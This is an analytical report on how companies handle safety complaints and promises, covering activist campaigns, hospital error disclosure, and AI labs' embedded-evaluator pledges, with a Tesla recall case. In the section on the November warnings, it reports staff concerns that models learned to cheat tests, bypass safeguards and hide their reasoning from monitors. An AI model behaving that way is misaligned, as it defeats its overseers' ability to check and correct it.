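*Through the mud or in the boardroom* (Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox, 2016) separates the kinds of pressure that many studies combine. Its database of environmental campaigns against 331 large American companies goes back to 1971 and covers protests, boycotts, lawsuits and shareholder votes. Social movement groups relied more on protests and boycotts, while religious groups and activist investors relied more on lawsuits and votes.

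*Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics*, published in strategy+business, found that companies that had conceded before were more likely to face further protests and boycotts. But companies that had given way to investors were less likely to face hostile shareholder votes later, presumably because the investors saw them as responsive and felt less need to act. These findings support the manager's argument better than the comparison of resistant and receptive companies does, but only for the most confrontational tactics.

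The difference makes sense if the two groups want different things from a campaign. Investors own part of the company and may be satisfied once it deals with the problem. A protest group may want to change a whole industry, and may see a company that has conceded once as a chance for another public victory. But the companies that conceded may also have had worse environmental problems, which would have drawn more protests whatever they did.

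Employees who use an internal channel are probably more like the investors. They deal with the company every day, many own shares in it, and they risk their jobs by going public, so they have good reason to stop once the company has dealt with their concern. A company therefore shouldn't use its experience with campaigners to predict how staff will react to a concession. But staff who have lost faith in the company, or who want the whole industry to slow down, may act more like a protest group.

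Companies may also get better at handling pressure. Colorado State University's *Research identifies tactics for successful activist campaigns* reports that companies that have dealt with activists before and adapted their practices appear more resistant to later influence. This seems to conflict with the finding that reports and committees make companies more receptive. But a company that has already fixed the worst problems has fewer good reasons to give way again. It may also have learned how to refuse. For a safety complaint, it matters most which of these explains the resistance, and activists' success rates alone don't show that.

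### When voluntary changes reduce demands

Partial concessions can also make people ask for less, the opposite of what the manager fears. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2017), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz gave American voters, environmental activists and government officials information about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured whether they still wanted tougher regulation. Fairly modest programmes reduced the demand for regulation in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part.

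In related experiments, deep reforms reduced environmentalists' demands more than shallow ones did, but again only if all the companies joined. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each one changed. An AI company that makes even a generous concession alone may therefore do little to reduce demands for regulation. The same concession by all the leading companies could have a much larger effect.

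But the effect may be weak among the general public. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) reports that a repeat of the experiment found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, a marginally significant result. The researchers also studied neonicotinoids, a group of pesticides. People who believed the problem was already being solved tended to support regulation less, but another effect of the companies' efforts increased support. The two effects could roughly cancel out.

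The experiments give little reason to think that voluntary changes make the public demand much more or much less regulation. They are weaker evidence about activists and officials, because the repeat study tested ordinary people. Most participants also had not personally suffered from the environmental problem they were asked about. Someone whose child has received dangerous advice from a chatbot is unlikely to lose interest because the industry has adopted a voluntary code.

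A drop in demands would not always be good news either. If a modest programme wrongly persuades people that the companies have solved a problem, fewer will press for the rest of the solution. A company that judges its concessions by how many complaints follow could end up choosing changes that reassure people over more effective ones.

### Hospitals that admitted their mistakes

If visible concessions encourage demands, a hospital that openly admits mistakes and offers money for them should attract many more claims. The University of Michigan's hospitals began doing this in 2001. When a patient suffered harm, they investigated and explained what had happened. If they had been at fault, they apologised and offered compensation. If they concluded that the care had been reasonable, they explained why and were prepared to defend it in court.

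*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), by Allen Kachalia and colleagues, examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007 and compared the rates before and after the hospitals had fully introduced the programme.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
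| Median time to resolve a claim, in years | 1.36 | 0.95 | −30% |

The hospitals' spending on compensation and legal costs also fell. There was no comparison group, malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period, and the hospitals may have become safer, so the programme may not have caused all of these declines. But claims did not surge, even though patients and their lawyers had a financial reason to notice that the hospitals were willing to pay.

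The programme tests the manager's argument quite well in one respect, because paying one patient does nothing for the next patient's injury. A payment can therefore only encourage later claimants, not satisfy them. Claims still fell, possibly because many patients sue to find out what happened and the hospitals were now telling them.

The comparison with AI companies has limits. The hospitals offered a nearly full answer to each patient's claim rather than a partial one. Most claims concerned a past injury to one person, while a fault in a chatbot can keep harming thousands. An AI company that pays one family and leaves the fault in place should expect claims from others. The hospitals' experience applies best to complaints that a company can investigate and answer individually, such as a user's injury or an employee's warning about a particular test.

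The hospitals also defended care that they considered reasonable, which gave people with weak claims little reason to expect a payment. They could therefore become more receptive to sound claims without encouraging weak ones.

### A second failure

Customers often forgive one mistake but not two. In *A Longitudinal Study of Complaining Customers' Evaluations of Multiple Service Failures and Recovery Efforts* (2002), James Maxham and Richard Netemeyer surveyed the same customers over time, through a first failure, the firm's response, and a second failure.

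After one failure, a very good response could leave customers more satisfied than before, which researchers call the *recovery paradox*. This effect did not occur after a second failure, even when the firm responded well both times. Customers ended up with a better opinion of the firm when it handled their first complaint badly and their second well than when it did the reverse.

Maxham and Netemeyer measured customers' opinions and intentions, such as whether they would buy again or recommend the firm, but did not count further demands. The customers in their study had ordinary service problems. If a product has injured a child, even a perfect apology is unlikely to leave the family more satisfied than before. But AI companies probably lose at least as much goodwill after a second safety failure, because it suggests that the company either misunderstood the hazard or didn't check its fix.

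Demands may also grow after a partial concession because the concession didn't fix the problem. When Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a first fix, Austin's school district only repeated its request. If a complainant in the district's position later demanded outside testing as well, a manager might conclude that the first fix had encouraged it, but the complainant could equally have lost confidence in the company's own tests. The two explanations call for opposite responses, because a refusal might discourage an opportunist but would only deepen the distrust of someone let down by a failed fix.

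### Which complaints a company rewards

People learn from a concession both whether the company gives way and what made it do so. In the invented example, the partial fix followed an internal complaint, so people became more hopeful about complaining inside. Suppose instead that the company ignores the internal complaint and makes the same fix only after a newspaper publishes the story. People now put the chance of success at 70% if they go public, but still at 20% if they complain inside. With 70 of the harm remaining, going public is worth 49, more than its cost of 46, and complaining inside is worth 14, less than its cost of 15. The next person with a complaint would therefore take it to the press.

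Microsoft changed its image generator only after Shane Jones had written to a regulator and the press had covered his complaint. Colleagues who followed the case could reasonably conclude that complaining outside the company had worked where internal reports had failed.

A company can also influence which complaints people make. Suppose it investigates every complaint, and people can see that sound ones have a 40% chance of success and unsound ones only 5%. A sound complaint about a harm of 70 is still worth 28. An unsound complaint that alleges a harm of 100 is worth only 5, so people who know their case is weak won't bother. The company can therefore discourage unsound complaints without refusing sound ones, although it will still receive mistaken complaints because many people don't know how strong their case is.

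This works only if people can tell why the company gave way. If the company in the manager's example announces outside tests for its most powerful model without giving a reason, staff may think it responded to pressure, and that more pressure will win tests for the other models. It could instead explain that the most powerful model did worst in its internal tests, and publish what internal result would lead it to arrange outside tests for the others. Staff who want more tests would then know what evidence to look for.

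## Checking promises made under pressure

A company that publishes the conditions for its next safety measure has made a promise, and staff will watch to see whether the company keeps it. Companies often make such promises within days of an accident or a resignation, when reassuring words are easier to agree on than a deadline.

Suppose the company whose chatbot gave wrong doses of children's medicine announces that it "takes this extremely seriously and will strengthen its safeguards". Nobody could show that it had broken this promise. It could instead promise that its head of health products will fix the confusion between pounds and kilograms by 1 March, that an outside laboratory will then find fewer than one wrong dose in 1,000 answers, and that the company will stop the chatbot from giving children's doses if it fails this test. People can check this version because it names an action,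 a date, a person responsible, a measure, an outside checker and a consequence.

If the laboratory asks 1,000 questions and sees no wrong doses, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. The laboratory would have to ask about 3,000 questions without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

An honest promise may lack some of these features. A company that doesn't yet understand a fault can't sensibly give a date for fixing it, but it can say when it will report what it has found.

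### When daily work ignores the policy

Sociologists call it *decoupling* when an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't follow it in its daily work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the structures outsiders expect, and keep them separate from the actual work when the two conflict. This can happen without bad faith, because the executive who announces a safety policy is seldom the engineer whose deadline it threatens.

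After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that for years had no compulsory outside checks. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners had joined the programme raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% relative to similar plants whose owners had not. Companies chose whether to join, and statistical methods can only partly correct for this, so the programme may not have caused the difference. But membership was no evidence that a plant was getting cleaner faster than its rivals.

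In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied when large companies that announced share buybacks failed to carry them out. Companies were less likely to follow through when their top executives had power over the board, and when they had links to other companies that had not followed through. Someone who does not depend on a powerful chief executive should therefore check that executive's promises.

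AI companies have an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary promises. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarises an assessment of 16 companies that made safety commitments to the White House from 2023 onwards. They scored 53% on average, but only 34.4% on third-party reporting and 17% on protecting model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights. The assessment relied on public disclosures, so some of those companies may have had good security that they did not disclose.

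### From the staff letter to a pledge

In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", AI staff asked the US government for ways to slow development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

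Four days later, Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. AI companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek a global agreement. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. Anthropic would give evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to check whether it followed its safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training. According to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, Sam Altman called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same".

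This was a partial concession to the staff, who had asked for a way to slow AI down rather than for inspectors. Amodei argued that the two were connected, because companies would agree on standards more easily if evaluators could verify that everyone was keeping them. That is plausible, since no company wants to slow down on a rival's word alone.

Amodei's promise was fairly easy to check. Someone who knows what access Anthropic employees have can compare it with the access evaluators get, and a brief visit would not count as "permanent". Altman promised only to share more "soon". Neither man said what would happen if his company didn't keep its promise.

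On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of their safety controls. This promise was weaker than Altman's because a company can arrange an independent assessment without giving anyone the same access as an employee.

### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic itself would pay for Accenture's work. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies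 and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems unlikely to meet the first condition, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic had announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's models to large companies.

The agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, came much closer to the pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worried architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. The team's METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its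 work.

Anthropic did not offer all of this at first. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic has therefore delivered most of the access it promised to one evaluator within five weeks. Its agreements with others are more limited. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The METR team's reporting is still untested. By 5 November, METR had listed nothing identified as the embedded team's own report. It had listed two reviews of chapters from Anthropic's August risk report, but it had done this kind of review before the pledge.

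Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a company of this size. "Something goes unreviewed," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is right that the team can cover only part of the company's work, so it matters a great deal whether METR or Anthropic chooses which part.

### What OpenAI has delivered

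OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, just over nine weeks after Altman's promise. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

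| | Promised in September | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Close to that of its risk assessment teams, with three main exclusions | Selected models, data and records, agreed with each assessor; no internal Slack |
| Talking to staff | Not specified | Staff encouraged to share information | Apollo may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
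| Duration | Permanent at Anthropic; not specified at OpenAI | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce; none reported for the others |
| Publication | Evaluators report incidents | METR publishes without a veto | Two reports from Apollo; nothing public from Transluce on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Not specified | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

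Under the new terms, OpenAI may not remove a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable, which is an improvement on its earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In a trial of embedded evaluation that summer, METR and Redwood Research could not reveal where OpenAI had redacted their public summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

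But the agreements do not give anyone an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would hardly be an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo's researchers have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious worry therefore could not raise it privately with Apollo.

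The agreements also leave out the first job that Amodei gave embedded evaluators. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come close in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to study how test results affect model release decisions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's work was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the quoted words are from OpenAI.

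OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The board's safety committee will see full reports and can question the assessors directly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI also has good reason to worry about security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

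These reasons could justify narrower access, but OpenAI hasn't said that it is changing Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers it dismissed, thinks "employee-like access" was an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. His colleague Mikita Balesni recalls that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, and that nobody could tell him why, given Altman's promise. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support them. The agreements are a useful concession but fall well short of the September promise, and only OpenAI can say whether it has postponed the rest or dropped it.

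How the assessors are paid matters less than critics may assume. OpenAI is paying Apollo and Goodfire, while METR and Transluce will take no fee but may accept computing credits. A fixed fee would meet the researchers' condition that payment must not depend on the findings. Goodfire's position is more concerning because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work closer to consultancy than to inspection.

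### The November warnings

Eight days after OpenAI signed, Axios published the staff warnings about unreleased models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two main problems employees described. Models rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat and bypass their safeguards, and the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

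These complaints were about a hazard that had not been fixed. Evaluators can tell a company that its models hide their reasoning, but having evaluators there doesn't stop it. Apollo's assignment covers this problem, but its team had barely started.

OpenAI replied that new safety requirements "could" slow its releases, wording that does not commit it to any delay. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining one recent model to strengthen security.

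Amodei's announcement on 30 November of a further delay of at least six weeks was more precise because it named the activity and a minimum time. But outsiders still can't confirm the delay, because they have never seen the original schedule. A mid-February start would fulfill the promise if Anthropic had planned to start in January, but it would not be a delay if Anthropic could never have started sooner. METR's embedded team could determine which is true if it can see the old plans, and Anthropic could ask it to publish the answer.

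### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It removed that promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

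Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. It instead put more weight on published safety plans and regular risk reports, which outsiders can read whether or not the company pauses.

The argument has some force, since a pause by one company may achieve little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. The new condition is also harder to check, because a "significant lead" depends on what rivals are building in secret. Under the old condition, outsiders could at least ask whether Anthropic had the safeguards its policy required. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, which showed that it would still sometimes slow down without a promise to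 do so, but it can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

### The offer to revise a draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal AI bill, which became public on 16 October, also seemed to conflict with an earlier position. In June the company wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would have overridden several state rules. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft offered in return a federal power to block models, but only for imminent dangers and with thresholds that mirror those in California's SB 53.

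Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on whether the draft bill was a "strong" law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on auditors' access to the ones in a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act. But he thought its emergency powers were weaker than the rival bill's, and noted that a company might reasonably fear that an administration would abuse such powers. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that political support for regulation had grown since the summer, so a new bill should have gone further than the old one.

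thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responding to four criticisms. He promised to change the bill's text on only one, the overriding of state law. He welcomed further discussion of the court's powers and the damage thresholds. On this summer's incidents, he said the company was still working on stricter reporting rules.

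Cimino specified what would be done and on what subject, but not when. The promise will still be easy to check because anyone can compare the next draft with the leaked one. Wiblin says Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better but treated this as a communication problem. If the dispute is about who can stop an AI company, better communication won't resolve it.

### Apology, denial and explanation

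Timothy Coombs's *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis* (2007) sets out *situational crisis communication theory*, which matches an organisation's response to how much people blame it. An organisation can deny a false rumour. If a technical fault caused an accident, the organisation can explain that it did not intend or could not control what happened. If it could have prevented the harm, it should apologise and compensate the victims. Coombs says organisations should warn and protect people before doing any of this.

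Coombs's theory is especially relevant to repeated complaints because people blame an organisation more if it has had similar crises before. He therefore advises such an organisation to treat another accident as if it had been preventable. A company that blames its third safety failure on an unforeseeable fault will probably persuade few people, even if the explanation is true.

Experiments support only part of this advice. An-Sofie Claeys, Verolien Cauberghe and Patrick Vyncke tested it on 316 people in *Restoring Reputations in Times of Crisis* (2010). Preventable crises damaged an organisation's reputation most, and apology or compensation restored it best. But matching the response to the type of crisis, the central idea of the theory, made no significant difference. Such experiments measure what people think shortly after reading about a crisis, so they can't show how people react months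 later if the hazard is still there.

Denying a complaint is risky when evidence may later support it. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues found that an apology repaired trust better than a denial after a failure of competence, while a denial worked better against an accusation of dishonesty. They also found that an apology worked better if evidence later showed guilt, and a denial if it showed innocence. An AI company should therefore investigate a safety complaint before denying it, especially when staff or outside testers may hold evidence.

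A good explanation can help even when nothing changes. John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt combined 54 samples in *To Justify or Excuse?* (2003) and found that explanations made people see decisions as fairer and reduced retaliation. Excuses, which explain why the decision-maker had little choice, worked better than justifications, which appeal to a higher goal. Staff may therefore respond better if an AI company shows them why a fix will take six weeks than if it tells them how much good its models will do.

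An apology can make matters worse if the problem continues. Basil Halperin, Benjamin Ho, John List and Ian Muir tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late (*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, 2022). Apologies worked best with a voucher for a future trip. Some were worse than sending nothing, particularly repeated apologies and those that promised to do better.

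A promise to do better raises the standard by which people judge the next failure, and this is probably true of safety failures as well as minor grievances like a late taxi. If a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose, the company apologizes, and the chatbot then gives her another wrong dose, she knows that the company was aware of the danger and left the feature on. A company that can't yet fix a hazard should therefore pair its apology with something it can do immediately, such as switching off the feature, and avoid promising that the fault will never recur.

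### Signs that a company is narrowing a promise

Companies seldom announce that they are abandoning a promise. They are more likely to reduce it in ways that a careful reader can spot:

- *The company measures itself against an easier promise.* When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As thezvi noticed, it did not mention Altman's pledge.
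- *A precise phrase gives way to a vague one.* OpenAI now offers "deep access", which nobody can compare with an employee's.
- *The quantity stays the same but its meaning changes.* In 2023 OpenAI promised research on controlling superintelligent AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In 2024, after the former OpenAI researcher Jan Leike said the company had not kept this promise, Altman reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of its computing resources for safety measures, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports. The first version fixed an amount, which would shrink to 2% of the total if the company's computing power grew tenfold. The second grows with the company, but "safety measures" could include routine work that it would have done anyway.
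- *The change appears only in the small print.* Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety standards by the time a model reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, the company had set capability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A marked-up document on its website discussed the change, but the main list of revisions did not mention it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.
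- *A "first phase" has no second date.* Transluce's follow-up has a rough date and length. METR's second assessment at OpenAI still depended on agreeing its scope.
- *The company reports a fix that nobody has checked.* OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses they found in the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified this when they published.
- *Redactions hide the evidence that matters.* Evaluators can guard against this by stating what the missing material would have changed. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to their conclusions. If an evaluator who used to include such a statement leaves it out, readers should ask why.

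## Answering regulators and courts

A regulator or court can often make a company produce evidence it has withheld, and punish it for refusing, while an outside evaluator can only point out that the company has withheld it.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators start at the wide base with persuasion, which settles most cases. If a company doesn't cooperate, they move up to warnings, fines and criminal penalties, and finally suspend or revoke its licence. If it begins to cooperate, they return to milder measures. Persuasion works better when severe penalties are possible, because a company that could lose its licence has good reason to cooperate when first asked.

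Suppose a health regulator asks the company whose chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose. If the company promptly sends a figure and explains how it calculated it, the regulator may not need to go beyond persuasion. If the company instead sends a page about its commitment to safety, the regulator can legally require it to answer, order it to switch the feature off, or sue.

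In practice, pressure on AI companies doesn't always escalate in orderly steps. The United States doesn't require a federal licence to develop AI, so regulators there can't revoke one. If one authority chooses to wait, others can still act, and an injured family can sue a company that has cooperated with all of them. A regulator should also skip the milder steps if people could die while it waits for a reply to its first letter.

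Many official inquiries into AI companies start with requests for information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC used its power to study an industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The European Commission went further in May 2024, when it sent Microsoft a binding request about the risks of generative AI in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft could be fined up to 1% of its annual income or turnover if its answer was incomplete or misleading. Neither the orders nor the request was a finding that a product was unsafe.

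### Reporting a fault before anyone asks

A company that reports a fault early gives the people at risk a chance to protect themselves. It also gives the regulator a reason to trust the company's later answers and to keep to mild measures such as persuasion. The US Justice Department has a formal policy of leniency towards companies that report their own crimes, cooperate and put things right.

But early disclosure also gives evidence to anyone who might sue, and leniency from one authority does not bind the others. First accounts are often partly wrong, and a company that corrects one may seem to be changing its story. Technical details can help attackers if the weakness has not been fixed. These risks are good reasons to tell the affected organisation privately at first and to say what remains uncertain, but weaker reasons to tell nobody.

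### Whether a repair can count against the company

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses companies' fear that a court will treat a repair as an admission of fault. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use that measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule is partly meant to avoid discouraging repairs.

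A court may still allow the evidence for other purposes. If the company disputes that it controlled the product, or that a precaution was feasible, a later repair can help prove the disputed point. Lawyers can also use the evidence to contradict a witness. If the company's head of health products testifies that no chatbot could reliably tell pounds from kilograms, the family's lawyer may be able to show that engineers made the company's chatbot do so a month later. The company can avoid a dispute about feasibility by admitting that the fix was possible.

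The word "earlier" matters most when there are successive complaints. Suppose the chatbot harms one child in March, the company partly fixes the fault in April, and what remains of it harms another child in June. Rule 407 stops the first child's family from using the April fix to prove a defect, but it doesn't stop the second family, because the company made the fix before their child was hurt. The second family could argue that the fix shows the company already knew about the danger. A full fix in April would have carried much less risk, because it would probably have prevented the June injury.

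The rule has other limits. It doesn't exclude earlier complaints or staff warnings, and lawyers can usually demand records of a repair before trial even if the jury never sees them. Many federal courts admit a company's internal investigation of an accident, because finding a cause is not a repair. State courts have their own rules. Since a 1974 California Supreme Court decision, people suing there under strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, have been able to use later repairs as evidence.

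Rule 407 therefore removes only part of the legal reason for leaving a fault alone, but the rest is rarely strong enough to justify doing so. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of losing a $5 million claim, and a repair would raise that to 60%. The repair adds $500,000 to its expected loss. If the company leaves the fault in place and it injures another child, a similar claim adds $2.5 million. Waiting makes legal sense only if the chance of another injury is below 20%, and that threshold is lower still if a jury might award punitive damages against a company that knew of a danger and did nothing.

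### Tesla's recall and the check on it

Tesla's Autopilot adjusts a car's speed to the traffic and steers it within its lane. The driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with automatic steering engaged. The investigation began almost two years before the press started reporting on Lukasz Krupski's files.

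NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency set many aside, for example because another driver was at fault. In 211 of the rest, the Tesla had hit something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. For 109 crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of them an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Compared with similar systems from other carmakers, it combined weak checks on drivers with unusual freedom to use it.

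Tesla's own records suggested a smaller problem, with only nine warranty claims that might be related. But its cars mostly reported crashes in which airbags or similar devices had gone off. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record, so a company that judged its product by those reports could miss most crashes.

On 12 December 2023, after nearly two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles. It said it disagreed with the agency's analysis but was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. Owners received a software update. NHTSA closed its investigation because of the recall and announced a new one into whether the recall had worked (*EA22002 Close Resume*).

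NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter of 6 May, sets out the five parts of the update and the agency's questions about them.

| Problem | Tesla's change | What NHTSA questioned or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that the automatic steering has switched off | An optional setting that makes the car slow more noticeably when this happens | Existing owners had to turn the setting on, and could turn it off again, even while driving |
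| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | Weekly numbers of warnings |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla had since changed how sensitive the monitoring was |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated lapses | Weekly numbers of suspensions |
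| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models | Evidence that this would prevent crashes |

NHTSA also tested the update. When its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

NHTSA asked Tesla why it had released other updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes in which cars skidded on wet roads. A carmaker must notify owners of a recall and report how many cars it has fixed. If it makes a safety change as an ordinary update instead, the regulator may not know exactly what changed or whether the company later reversed it.

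NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars by 25 April 2024, with no recorded injuries. They included all three types of crash that had worried the agency: collisions with something ahead, skids, and drivers unknowingly switching off the automatic steering. The crashes were reason enough to investigate whether the fix had failed, but they didn't prove that the update was useless. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in the year or so to August 2023, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes in updated cars occurred over just more than four months, or fewer than five a month. The lower rate might reflect a large improvement, or only a preliminary count and the many cars that did not yet have the update.

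The agency therefore asked for the number of miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. Suppose cars without the update have two such crashes per 100 million Autopilot miles. If the updated cars had their 20 crashes over 1 billion Autopilot miles, their crash rate was the same, but if they drove 4 billion, it was three-quarters lower.

Tesla had until 1 July to answer 17 requests. It could be fined up to $27,168 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $136 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would cost less than $10 million a year, a small sum for a company of Tesla's size, so the threat of another recall or a court order probably mattered more. NHTSA (2024) later gave Tesla until 4 September to submit attachments about the updates Tesla had left out of the recall.

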